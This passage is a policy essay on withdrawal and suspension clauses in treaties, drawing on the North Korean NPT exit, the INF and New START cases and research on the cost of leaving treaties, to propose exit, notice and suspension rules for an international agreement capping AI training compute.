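All four clauses let the departing state judge for itself whether its interests are in danger. When President George W. Bush gave notice under the ABM Treaty in December 2001, he cited the threat of missile attacks by terrorists and rogue states, which Russia had not caused. President Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but acknowledged that the treaty allowed it, and the United States left six months later. The duty to give reasons did not restrain Washington, but it put the American argument on record.

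The formula also controls only the grounds for leaving, and Helfer finds that other clauses control the timing. Some treaties allow exit at any time, while others allow it only after a number of years, at fixed intervals, or on a particular occasion. A few end a state's membership automatically when it joins a replacement treaty. These rules can be combined. Huikuri (2023) notes that the Paris climate agreement barred withdrawal for three years and then required a year's notice.

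A departing state must keep performing its obligations during the notice period, and after it leaves it remains responsible for any breach it committed before then. Helfer argues that these rules discourage states from leaving to immediately do what the treaty forbade. The rules work only if somebody can still check what the state is doing.

### North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1992. The inspectors' samples suggested that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. In February 1993 the agency demanded access to two undeclared sites at the Yongbyon nuclear complex. On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it would withdraw from the treaty on 12 June, citing a joint American and South Korean military exercise and what it considered bias at the IAEA.

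Britain, Russia and the United States, the treaty's depositaries (the governments that keep its records), questioned whether these were extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject matter. In May the Security Council called on North Korea to reconsider. American and North Korean officials opened talks in New York on 2 June and issued a joint statement on 11 June, one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect. The United States gave assurances against the threat or use of force, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal for as long as it considered necessary.

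North Korea then claimed a special status under the treaty and restricted the inspectors. In 1994 it unloaded fuel containing plutonium from its reactor, which caused a second crisis. That October, under the Agreed Framework, it promised to freeze its reactors in return for deliveries of fuel oil and two new power reactors. The 1993 notice had helped North Korea get the talks, but the reactor fuel probably did more to get it the deal.

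The deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and the oil shipments stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day. It reckoned that 91 of the 92 days' notice had already run in 1993.

The legal dispute is mainly about whether North Korea revoked its withdrawal notice on 11 June 1993 or only paused it. The Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice before it takes effect but has no rule on pausing one. If North Korea had in effect revoked its notice, it needed to give another three months' notice and could not have left before 10 April 2003. If a notice can be paused, North Korea left on 11 January 2003. Finke describes the first notice as reversed, but North Korea had avoided saying so.

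Some lawyers doubt that North Korea ever validly left the NPT. In 2003 it cited hostile American policy and a resolution of the IAEA's board as its reasons, and one can argue that a state should not be able to rely on the consequences of its own breach. Article X also requires notice to every other party as well as the Security Council, and North Korea arguably notified only the Council. The opposing argument is that the clause lets each state judge its own supreme interests, so a withdrawal can be valid even if other parties think the reasons are bad.

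Finke writes that the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate. In October 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test, the Security Council demanded that the country retract its announcement of withdrawal. But the treaty's members have never jointly decided whether North Korea is still one of them. The chairs of their meetings have taken its nameplate into temporary custody to avoid a ruling.

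A better clause would have settled most of this in a few sentences. It would let a party cancel a withdrawal notice but not pause it. A party that cancelled and later decided to withdraw would have to start again with a full notice period. The clause would also name one official to certify the date a membership ends.

The clause could also count toward the notice period only the days on which inspectors have normal access, so a state that expelled them would pause its own withdrawal. This would have mattered in 2003, when inspectors had left North Korea before it announced its withdrawal. However, the parties might disagree about whether access was normal, so the inspectorate would have to certify that as well.

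The Non-Proliferation Treaty also does not say what a departing state may keep. North Korea acquired nuclear skills and materials as a member, then claimed to be free of inspection. In Resolution 1887 (2009), the Security Council promised to address any future notice of withdrawal without delay, and encouraged exporters to require that inspections of supplied nuclear material continue after a withdrawal. An AI agreement could similarly oblige a departing state to return the chips it was allowed to buy only because it accepted inspections, or to keep them under monitoring for some years.

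None of these rules would have kept North Korea in the treaty, since it could have given fresh notice and left in April 2003. The Security Council had the matter before it that spring and took no action. In practice, the bad drafting put three months of North Korea's obligations in dispute and led to more than two decades of argument. Some governments may have found the ambiguity useful, because it let them keep insisting that North Korea was bound.

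### The INF Treaty in 2019

The United States had accused Russia since 2014 of testing a cruise missile that the INF Treaty banned. In October 2018 President Trump announced that he would leave the treaty, and he mentioned China's missiles as well as Russia's. China had never joined and had built many missiles of the banned kind. In December the State Department gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance. Russia denied the violation.

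On 1 February 2019 the United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and announced that it would suspend its obligations from the following day because of Russia's material breach. The treaty had no suspension clause, so the suspension rested on the general law of treaties. Russia declared its own suspension on 2 February. American officials said they would reconsider if Russia destroyed the missiles they said violated the treaty, but Russia did not, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

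The suspension removed most of the effect of the notice period. In March the Pentagon said it would start making components for missile tests, work that the treaty would have forbidden before 2 February. On 18 August, 16 days after the treaty ended, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that flew more than 500 km.

The American approach has a fair defence, since a state whose partner has been violating a treaty for years has little reason to comply for six more months. But the two sides disputed the breach, and each freed itself from the treaty based on its own accusation. If a party to an AI agreement could give four months' notice and suspend the cap the next day, it could finish a forbidden training run before its withdrawal took effect. The clause should therefore bar a party that has given notice from suspending the cap, unless inspectors have confirmed another party's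 breach.

North Korea's 1993 notice led to talks and a joint statement, while the American notice did not change Russian policy. One likely reason is that Russia doubted complying would keep the United States in the treaty, given what Trump had said about China. A threat to withdraw can win concessions only if the other side believes that conceding will prevent the withdrawal.

### Finke's proposal for an AI agreement

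Finke asks how an agreement to limit AI should end, a question earlier proposals had mostly left open. He assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to cap training compute, and that a few states with weaker but significant AI industries stay outside. No signatory can remotely switch off another's computers, so a state's main reason to comply is the damage a violation would do to its reputation.

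Finke's survey covers arms control treaties, including the four above except the INF Treaty, and agreements on naval forces, biological weapons, climate and the ozone layer. None of them sets out conditions for ending the treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit terms are mostly for a state that wants to leave early. Finke wants negotiators of AI agreements to fill this gap with what he calls relaxation conditions, tests that raise the cap once they are met.

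Finke judges possible conditions on four criteria. *Accuracy* means a condition tracks whether the risks have really fallen, even when companies try to game it. *Verifiability* means everyone can tell whether the parties have met it. *Preservation of sovereignty* means a state whose assessment changes has a plausible way out. *Precedent* means similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties. He ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, assuming governments would fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

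| Way of ending or relaxing the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal for extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
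| Leaving the conditions for later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

These are Finke's own qualitative ratings, and he does not add them up. His proposal combines several rows. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would draft relaxation conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Any party could withdraw because of extraordinary events by giving four months' notice.

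Finke takes the idea of deferring the hard part from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed states to research and left binding limits to the Montreal Protocol two years later. He reverses the order, so that the limits apply from the start and the conditions for lifting them come later. That suits a fast-moving technology. But a two-year extension needs agreement, so a party that wants to be free of the limits after five years only has to reject every draft, without ever using the withdrawal clause or explaining itself.

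### Does four months' notice cover the risk?

Finke bases the notice period on one scenario, in which a state outside the agreement, previously well behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre for them. He wants the members to have time to stay ahead. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale centre takes 12 months, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI, and the fastest completed build of a frontier centre took about four months. He therefore recommends four months' notice.

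Suppose the cap is 10^26 operations. An outsider with 100,000 chips would need four months to open its data centre and another 116 days for a training run ten times the size of the cap. A member with 500,000 chips would need only 23 days for that run, but could not start until its notice expired. If it gave notice on the day construction began, it would finish about three months before the outsider. To avoid finishing after the outsider, its intelligence agencies and politicians would therefore have only about three months to notice the construction and decide to leave.

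If the outsider also has 500,000 chips, which is closer to what a gigawatt could power, that margin disappears. Each week the member spends deciding then puts it a week behind, unless its training methods are better. If the outsider rents or converts an existing centre, it has no construction to wait for, and four months' notice is far too long. Finke acknowledges that build times may fall and that his figure assumes members cannot reliably foresee or prevent an outsider's growth.

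A notice period also protects the remaining members from the one that leaves, and a longer period protects them better. A departing member may already own large data centres, and a cap on training runs would not stop it from preparing data, hiring and testing during the notice period. *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau 2010) examined a sample of treaties in which, as Helfer reports, the most common notice periods were twelve and six months. Notice tended to be longer where each party could gain by cheating while the others complied, as it could under a compute cap. Finke's four months is at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements for which Koremenos and Nau recorded a notice period, so roughly seven in ten require more notice.

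The two purposes conflict because Finke uses individual withdrawal to deal with an outside rival. All the members face that rival, so they could respond together and keep the agreement. The text could let them raise the cap by an emergency vote within, say, 14 days. Since one large member might block the vote to help a friendly outsider, the agreement could also give each member a matching right, which would let it train up to the level the outsider has demonstrably reached. Inspections would continue throughout. With those rules in place, ordinary withdrawal could require six or twelve months' notice.

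### Would an agreement without outsiders need the clause?

Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. He cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty and the controversial use of the withdrawal clauses in the ABM Treaty and the NPT.

The naval treaty, which limited the warships of five powers from 1922, is weak support for this. It had no clause for extraordinary events, but once the first term of about 14 years was nearly over, any party could end it with two years' notice, without giving a reason. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty expired for all five powers at the end of 1936. It is still a useful precedent for blocking early exit from a fixed term, which a five-year AI agreement could reasonably do too.

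A state may also want a way out because another member cheats, as the United States said Russia had in 2019, or because an accident shows that the cap is badly designed. Finke's own criteria count against dropping the clause. He ranks sovereignty second, gives an agreement with no ending condition a low rating for sovereignty, and warns that a state with too little freedom is more likely to violate the agreement. In his scenario, nobody can physically stop such a violation.

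Finke also suggests that the rise of an outside rival might let a state leave under the Vienna Convention's rule on changed circumstances. But that rule covers only unforeseen changes, and negotiators who had discussed the rival could hardly say they had not foreseen it.

### What leaving costs

If reputation is the main restraint on leaving, drafters need to know how much leaving harms a state. Withdrawals are infrequent but normal. Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals between 1945 and 2004 from 5,416 multilateral agreements, concentrated in 191 of those agreements. The best evidence on the consequences is Schmidt's *Damaged Relations*, which examines how other states behave towards a state that has left.

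Schmidt compiled ratifications of 2,579 multilateral treaties from 1945 to 2010. On 572 occasions a state left a treaty while others stayed in it. Schmidt analysed the 222 cases in which that state was the first to leave, since later departures might have been prompted by the first. For each other state, Schmidt counted the treaties it ratified each year that the leaver already belonged to. Schmidt then compared these counts before and after the withdrawal was announced, for the treaty's remaining members and for similar states outside it, matched on trade, power, democracy and past co-operation with the leaver.

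Over seven years, the members' ratifications fell by 7.9% relative to those of the matched outsiders. The drop was 5.3% one year after the exit and 9.8% after four years. The outsiders showed no comparable change, which suggests that leaving damages particular relationships more than a state's general reputation. The decline began only after the announcement, so it is less likely to reflect a relationship that was already deteriorating.

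The effect is modest in absolute terms. An average treaty has about 25 members, which together would have ratified about 368 treaties alongside the leaver over seven years. Schmidt estimates that withdrawal reduces this by 29, or about one treaty per member. A government that thinks its security is at stake is unlikely to stay in an AI agreement to avoid that.

But the average may understate the cost of leaving an important treaty. It includes exits that few people noticed, and Schmidt found larger effects when a withdrawal attracted more attention. Exits from security and economic treaties also reduced co-operation on other subjects. However, only nine of the 222 exits were from security treaties, and the study excludes two-party treaties, so it provides no direct evidence on cases like the ABM and INF withdrawals. It also counts only treaty ratifications, so it would miss retaliation through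 tariffs or export controls.

### Easy exit and hard exit

Helfer makes the main argument for easy exit, that exit clauses work like insurance and so encourage states to join and accept deeper obligations. By contrast, *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* (2018) presents an economic model in which uncertainty about future domestic policy makes co-operation attractive but also creates a risk that a country will renege, which lowers the best initial level of co-operation. In the model, though, it is never best to co-operate so little that exit becomes impossible. The two arguments are compatible because a state can renege with or without a lawful exit. An exit clause may let states co-operate more deeply than they would without one, while the risk of exit still keeps them short of full co-operation.

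A long notice period may also attract members. According to *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020), a state is more willing to join if it knows that the others cannot leave suddenly. So a drafter can allow exit but require long notice.

Making exit harder does not always make a threat to leave less useful. Investment treaties often contain sunset clauses, which protect existing foreign investors for 5 to 20 years after one state ends the treaty. Wu (2024), in *Strategized Exit*, examined 473 such treaties and found that countries receiving investment were more likely to end a treaty unilaterally when the sunset period was longer, particularly when their growth was slowing. Wu argues that ending the treaty puts pressure on the partner, whose future investors lose protection, while existing investors stay covered. Indonesia ended its treaty with Singapore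 in 2016, which triggered a ten-year sunset period, and the two signed a new treaty in 2018.

The finding is a correlation, and states that agreed to long sunset periods may differ in other ways. But it suggests that a long delay can make a threat to withdraw less damaging to the state making it, because that state postpones most of its own losses. North Korea's three months' notice had a similar advantage, since North Korea gave up nothing during that period and could halt its withdrawal on the last day.

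To reduce that advantage, a clause can penalize a state as soon as it gives notice. The state could lose its vote on revising the cap and its access to chips supplied under the agreement, and face more frequent inspections until it left. If it cancelled the notice, it would recover these rights but could not give notice again for a year, except in response to a confirmed breach. A government that really meant to leave would accept these penalties, while one that mainly wanted talks would have a reason to ask for talks before giving notice.

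## Deciding whether and how a party may suspend

A party pressing for talks gives up less by suspending part of an agreement than by giving notice to leave it. Arms control treaties usually have detailed rules on withdrawal and none on suspension, and New START followed that pattern. Russia suspended it anyway in February 2023, and the treaty ran for its last three years without inspections.

### What New START limited and how the parties checked it

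New START came into force on 5 February 2011, and the United States and Russia both met its three central limits by the 2018 deadline. Each could have 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed launchers (land-based missiles, submarine missiles and heavy bombers) and 800 launchers in total, deployed or not. *New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026) explains that the limit of 800 stopped either side from keeping a large stock of spare launchers for a quick build-up. Each bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry.

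Under New START, each side could carry out 18 inspections a year. The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) describes how inspectors checked warhead numbers. When they arrived at a missile or submarine base, they received a declaration of how many warheads were on each deployed missile there, then picked one missile and counted its warheads. They could do this for up to ten missiles a year, which made a false declaration risky.

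Under New START, the United States and Russia exchanged full databases of their forces twice a year and notified each other when a missile or launcher moved or changed status. The Bilateral Consultative Commission met at least twice a year to sort out disputes. By February 2023 the parties had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), a note in the *American Journal of International Law*.

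The Deep Cuts Commission, a group of arms control experts, thinks each side could probably monitor the 700 and 800 limits with its own satellites. Warheads are much harder to count by satellite, so the 1,550 limit depended most on inspections and notifications.

### How Russia suspended the treaty in stages

The two countries paused inspections by agreement in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In February 2021, two days before the treaty was due to expire, Presidents Biden and Putin extended it for five years, the only extension it allowed. Inspections still did not resume. In June 2022, four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the United States ended the pause, and in August it told Russia it intended to inspect. Russia responded almost at once by exempting all its facilities from inspection.

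Russia relied on a paragraph in the treaty's protocol that allows temporary exemptions. It complained that American travel and visa restrictions prevented its inspectors from reaching the United States. The State Department replied that the paragraph covered specific conditions at specific facilities, and that Russia had not named any. It also denied that anything prevented Russian inspectors from travelling.

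The commission was to discuss this in Cairo from 29 November 2022. Russia postponed the meeting shortly before it was due to begin and did not hold it within the treaty's 45-day limit. The Arms Control Association, a Washington group that campaigns for arms control, reported that Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, attributed the decision to "the political level". On 31 January 2023 the State Department found Russia in breach on both counts, and a senior department official called both breaches "easily remedied".

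Three weeks later, on 21 February, Putin announced the suspension in a speech to parliament. He said Russia would resume participation only if the United States cut off support for Ukraine and brought France and Britain into arms control talks (Bugos 2023, *Russia Suspends New START*). Parliament approved the suspension the next day, and Putin signed the law on 28 February, according to the research website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023). Under that law, only the president can decide to return (Arms Control Association, *World Faults Russia's New START Suspension*).

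The Russian Foreign Ministry said Russia would keep observing the numerical limits for the life of the treaty and giving notice of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. The ministry called the suspension reversible if Washington made "honest efforts towards general de-escalation", and it urged the United States not to hinder the treaty's resumption. Ryabkov, quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), said the Americans should show they were ready to abandon their hostile policy, mainly over Ukraine. None of these conditions included a test that the United States could prove it had met.

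### The legal argument

Russia argued both that circumstances had changed and that the United States was in breach. Its Foreign Ministry pointed to the treaty's preamble, which mentions mutual trust and co-operation. The ministry claimed that Russia would not have signed without those principles, and that the American aim of inflicting a "strategic defeat" on Russia was therefore a fundamental change of circumstances. It also treated the American, British and French nuclear forces as a single force that could be used against Russia.

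The ministry accused the United States of breaching the treaty by removing more than 100 American weapons from the count, either by renaming them or by converting them in ways that Russia could not check. It also accused the United States of helping Ukraine attack Russian bases covered by the treaty and then demanding to inspect those bases.

Rose Gottemoeller, the lead American negotiator, and her former colleague Marshall Brown replied that New START had no provision for suspension. They also argued that aid to Ukraine neither affected the basis of the treaty nor transformed the duties under it (Parsie 2024, *Has New START Reached a Dead End?*). The State Department agreed and considered Russia still bound, so in its view each missed data exchange was a new breach.

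The United States has the stronger argument on changed circumstances. Russia kept observing the warhead limits, which matter most to its security, but stopped sending data, even though the war had not made sending it radically more burdensome. Russia had a better case for keeping American inspectors away from bases under Ukrainian attack, but that would have justified pausing inspections only at those bases.

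The breach argument is sounder in legal form, because a party to a two-party treaty may suspend it if the other side commits a material breach. But Russia had complained about the American conversions since 2018 and still extended the treaty in 2021. Nobody could settle the matter, because the treaty left disputes to the commission, whose meetings Russia would not attend.

### The American countermeasures

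The United States responded with countermeasures. A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that international law allows in response to a breach, if it is proportionate and aimed at restoring compliance. The State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) lists four, and each matched something Russia had already stopped doing.

| From | What the United States withheld | What Russia had stopped |
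|---|---|---|
| 30 March 2023 | Its half-yearly database | Its own database, due the same day |
| 1 June 2023 | Notifications about missiles and launchers | The same notifications, since 28 February |
| 1 June 2023 | Visas and flight clearances for Russian inspectors | Access for American inspectors, since August 2022 |
| 1 June 2023 | Telemetry, the data that missiles transmit during test flights | The commission meetings at which the parties chose which launches to share data on |

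The United States kept to the central limits and continued to notify Russia of missile launches and major exercises under older agreements. It told Russia about the countermeasures in advance and offered to reverse them if Russia returned to compliance.

Reversibility was partly a legal requirement, because a countermeasure is meant to bring the other side back to its obligations and so must leave both sides able to resume them. The United States could reissue visas within weeks and hand over the withheld databases later. Deploying hundreds of extra warheads would have been much harder to undo, and out of proportion to missing paperwork and inspections.

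The choice of countermeasures also protected the American legal position. The United States had suspended the INF Treaty in 2019. If it had also suspended New START, both sides would have been free of their duties, and the United States could no longer have called Russia's conduct a continuing breach. A senior official told *The Wall Street Journal* that the law allowed countermeasures "without actually suspending the treaty ourselves". In May the government also published its main totals, including 1,419 deployed warheads, to encourage openness.

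Some American critics thought this response far too mild. The National Institute for Public Policy (2023), a think tank, recalled that in 2010 the Obama administration had pressed for quick approval of the treaty because losing inspections was dangerous. By 2023 Gottemoeller and Brown did not consider the suspension an extraordinary event that jeopardized American interests. These positions are inconsistent, but the main alternative was withdrawal, which would have freed Russia from the warhead limit when it had just declared 1,549 warheads, one below the maximum.

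### Did Russia keep to the limits?

The State Department had to report to the Senate each year on Russian compliance. After the checks stopped, its findings on the warhead limit changed less than one might expect.

| Year | Finding on the limit of 1,550 warheads |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Could not confirm compliance throughout the year, but Russia was likely under the limit at the end |
| 2023 | Russia likely did not exceed the limit |
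| 2024 | High confidence that there was no large-scale excess, but Russia was probably close to the limit for much of the year and may have gone slightly over at times |

In each report the State Department declined to find that Russia's non-compliance threatened American national security. Matthew Costlow, quoted by Parsie, doubted that the government could be so sure, because Russia was near the limit in 2022 and had since fielded more missiles that can carry several warheads.

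Russia could have slightly exceeded the limit in 2024 without deliberately cheating. With one warhead to spare, it would have gone over whenever a submarine returned from maintenance and reloaded its missiles, unless Russia removed warheads elsewhere. Inspectors and notifications could have cleared up many such cases, although the State Department conceded that some uncertainty would have remained.

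The limits probably survived because neither country had to give up much to keep them. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* observes that each government had planned its new weapons on the assumption that neither would exceed the treaty's levels. Adding warheads would also be slow or risky. Putting 400 to 500 more on American submarines would take many months, as each submarine returned to port in turn. Loading weapons onto bombers could take only days or weeks but would expose them to accidents and terrorist attack.

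### Russia's offer and the lapse

New START could not be extended again, so without a new agreement its limits would end on 5 February 2026. On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to keep observing them for one more year if the United States acted "in a similar spirit". He did not offer to restore inspections or data exchanges, so his offer would in effect have prolonged the treaty in its suspended form. President Trump told a reporter that it "sounds like a good idea to me", but the Russian foreign ministry said he had not formally replied by 4 February.

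Accounts of New START's final days conflict. On 5 February the news site Axios reported that negotiators in Abu Dhabi had discussed an informal six-month understanding to respect the treaty's limits while talks resumed. Liang (2026) reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that Putin's spokesman confirmed the discussions but American officials did not. The same day Trump wrote that the United States should negotiate a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" rather than extend the old one.

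On 11 February the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did, and that it had reason to believe the Americans were in no hurry to exceed them. Asked later that month about a "gentlemen's agreement", Christopher Yeaw of the State Department said he knew of none, as Antiwar.com reported in *State Department Official*. Each side may therefore have stayed within the limits without promising the other anything, which gives planners on both sides little to rely on.

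The United States wanted a different treaty. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, complained in Geneva on 6 February that New START left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and did nothing about China's growing arsenal. China's ambassador answered that his country would not join disarmament negotiations at this stage. According to Lenta.ru's *В МИД высказались о продолжении переговоров с США по ДСНВ* (2026), Ryabkov said in August that China's refusal made the American idea of multilateral consultations unrealistic. He also complained that Washington reserved the right to exceed the old limits at any time.

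Trump, Putin and Xi met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, with nuclear weapons on the agenda. They promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" but announced no limits. A week earlier, The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) relayed a report that the three countries were discussing a commitment to restrict AI in their nuclear arsenals. The day after the summit, Ryabkov told reporters that it might become a starting point, but that there were no grounds to expect formal talks, either with the United States alone or among the three countries (RIA Novosti's *Рябков оценил возможность возобновления диалога по ядерным вооружениям* (2026)). No negotiations were under way in early December, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

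### Did the suspension work as leverage?

The suspension did not secure the conditions Putin had stated. American military aid to Ukraine continued for the rest of Biden's term, and France and Britain did not join talks on limits. American policy on Ukraine shifted under Trump in 2025, but Russia still did not restore inspections.

A simple brinkmanship calculation may help explain why. Suppose the United States would have lost 15 by abandoning Ukraine, 2 from the end of inspections and another 20 if the whole treaty collapsed. It should hold firm as long as 2 + 20*p* is less than 15, where *p* is the probability of collapse, which means at any risk below 65%. Russia kept the risk far below that by promising to respect the central limits. The promise reduced what Russia stood to lose by suspending, but it also removed most of the pressure on the United States.

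Russia may have had other aims. Analysts quoted by VOA described the suspension as "compellence", the use of nuclear threats to force political concessions. The Polish think tank PISM's *Russia Suspends the New START Treaty* (2023) similarly described it as a threat of an arms race that would cost Russia more than the United States. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *Did Putin just inch Russia and the U.S. closer to nuclear war?* (2023) suggested that Putin also wanted legal cover for having already barred inspectors, and to please hardliners at home. If his main purpose was to keep American officers off Russian bases in wartime, the suspension succeeded.

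Both countries lost information as a result. The United States no longer had a declared baseline for counting Russian warheads, and Russia lost its right to inspect American bases. Michael Elliott, who represented the American military in the New START negotiations, warned in CFR's *Nukes Without Limits?* that the ranges in intelligence estimates widen when inspections end, so commanders are likely to ask for more weapons.

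Russia also weakened American support for arms control. In February 2023 three senior Democratic senators who supported such treaties warned that compliance with New START would be critical to how the Senate viewed any future treaty with Moscow. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2026) cited Russia's violations in a letter arguing that the treaty no longer advanced meaningful arms control. When Putin made his offer, he was asking the United States to trust limits it could no longer check properly.

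The Arms Control Association's *Putin's Reckless Decision to "Suspend" New START* said on the day of the announcement that a lapse without a successor had become far more likely. The treaty did lapse without a successor, but the suspension was probably only one cause. The first Trump administration had already tried to bring China into the talks in 2020, long before the suspension, and the treaty would have needed a full replacement by 2026 in any case.

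### Forbidding suspension or leaving it out

Drafters of an AI agreement can forbid suspension, permit it within limits, or say nothing about it. Saying nothing is easiest to negotiate. It leaves the general law of treaties in place and lets the other parties call a suspension a breach, which carries some stigma. But when Russia suspended New START, it and the United States disagreed for three years about whether the suspension was legally valid. The treaty set no end date for the suspension, no conditions for ending it and no rule on how the other side could respond.

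A ban could state that any suspension counts as a material breach or as notice of withdrawal. A government would then have to comply or openly leave. Some would comply, but others that might only have paused would leave.

Whether a ban on suspension is worthwhile depends on how many of the governments that would have suspended would withdraw instead. In the earlier example, a suspension led to collapse one time in twenty, and a notice of withdrawal led to collapse half the time. A ban therefore makes the agreement safer only if fewer than one in ten of those governments withdraw, because 10% of 50% is 5%. A drafter who expects the parties to value the agreement highly might accept that risk, but a ban looks like a poor choice when the parties are two rival powers that both consider the technology vital to their security.

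### What the theory of escape clauses adds

Trade agreements have long included escape clauses, which let a government temporarily withdraw a promised tariff cut when imports suddenly threaten a domestic industry. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, argue that such clauses make agreements easier to reach and more durable when governments cannot predict the political pressure they will face at home. But using the clause must carry a penalty. A government that accepts the penalty shows that it intends to return to the agreement, since otherwise it could have broken it.

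George Downs and David Rocke had made a related argument in *Optimal Imperfection?* (1995). Negotiators do not know how hard interest groups will later press their governments, so penalties should be high enough to keep governments compliant most of the time, but low enough that a government under extreme pressure can break a rule, accept the penalty and stay in the system. Maximum penalties would make some governments refuse to sign, and could turn one unavoidable violation into a lasting conflict.

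Suppose staying in an agreement is worth 10 to a state. In a normal year it could gain 1 by stepping out, but each year there is a one-in-ten chance of a crisis that raises the gain to 12. Without an escape clause, stepping out ends the agreement, so the state complies in normal years and breaks the agreement in the first crisis. The chance that the agreement ends within ten years is about 65%.

An added clause could let the state suspend temporarily in exchange for a penalty. If the penalty is below 1, the state uses the clause every year and the agreement barely constrains it. If the penalty is above 10, the state prefers to break the agreement in a crisis. If it is between 1 and 10, the state suspends only in a crisis and then returns.

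The obvious objection to a legal pause is that it invites use. A government knows more about its own difficulties than its partners do, so it can present an ordinary inconvenience as an emergency. New START supports this objection to some extent. It had no suspension clause, but its paragraph on temporary exemptions was a small legal pause, which required nothing in return, and Russia stretched it to cover all its facilities.

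Trade history also includes the opposite mistake, making lawful suspension too difficult. Before 1995, a government that used the escape clause in the main trade agreement, the GATT, was expected to compensate its partners or face retaliation. Many governments therefore avoided the clause and pressed exporters into "voluntary" limits outside the rules. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Safeguards then banned those arrangements and made it easier to restrict imports lawfully. A government can do so for up to four years, extendable to eight, and in many cases its partners may not retaliate during the first three.

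The objection is mainly about what consequences suspension should carry and how much of the agreement a party may suspend. Russia suspended New START and the United States suspended the INF Treaty, although neither treaty had a clause allowing it. This suggests that leaving out such a clause does little to deter a determined government.

However, the theory only partly applies to AI. When a government ends a temporary tariff, most of the benefit ends too, whereas a state that suspends a compute cap keeps any model it trained. If that model is worth 15 to the state even in a normal year, only a price above 15 would deter it from suspending in normal years, but any price above 10 makes it leave the agreement. An escape clause can therefore work only for duties where the gain from suspending stops when the suspension does.

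### Which duties, for how long, and what must continue

An AI agreement could separate the duties a party may suspend from those it may not, as human rights law does. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets a state limit some rights during a public emergency, but it never permits torture or slavery. The state must tell the other parties which provisions it has set aside and why, and must also tell them when it ends the measures.

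| Duty | May a party suspend it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Staying under the compute cap | No | The state would keep any model it trained |
| Reporting large training runs and keeping monitoring equipment on | No | A short gap is enough for a forbidden run |
| Admitting inspectors to a named site | For up to ten days, if monitoring continues | An attack or accident may make a visit unsafe |
| Joint safety tests and sharing research | For up to 90 days | The parties can catch up later |
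| Supplying chips promised under the agreement | For up to 90 days | Deliveries can resume, and the delay puts pressure on the other side |

The rule on monitoring is the reverse of what Russia chose in 2023, when it kept the caps and stopped the checks. In the nuclear case, the other side could still see silos and submarines from space and would have had months to react to most additions. At the chip speed assumed earlier, a state with 500,000 chips would reach a cap of 10^26 operations in about 2.3 days. If monitoring stopped for a week, the state could complete a run about three times the permitted size, so its promise to respect the cap during that week would give the other parties very little assurance.

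The ten-day exemption for a site would need tighter wording than New START's. The state should have to name the site and the condition that prevents a visit, and it should be able to exempt only a small share of its computing capacity at once. The exemption should expire automatically. Under such a rule, Russia could have kept inspectors away from a base that Ukraine had just attacked, but it could not have closed all its bases because of a dispute over visas.

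Longer suspensions of the remaining duties could require 14 days' notice with reasons, and a party could suspend for no more than 90 days in any two years. The duties would then resume by default. The reasons should concern the agreement's subject, such as a leak of secrets through the inspectors or a breach by another party, because otherwise any quarrel could become a ground for suspension. To discourage suspension, the suspending state could lose its vote on the next revision of the cap for as long as the suspension lasts.

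The agreement should also specify in advance how the other parties may respond to a suspension. Each could suspend only the same duty, for the same period. After Russia suspended New START in 2023, the United States took about three months to put its four countermeasures in place and had to defend each one as proportionate and reversible. A matching rule would avoid most of that argument and make parties less tempted to respond to a pause in joint research by switching off the monitors.

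Russia wanted concessions on a war, which a 90-day pause would not have brought, so a government in its position might well ignore all these limits. But from the 91st day, the other parties could treat its failure to resume as a breach, and nobody would have to debate whether the suspension was valid.

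## Choosing sanctions that lapse or return at a deadline

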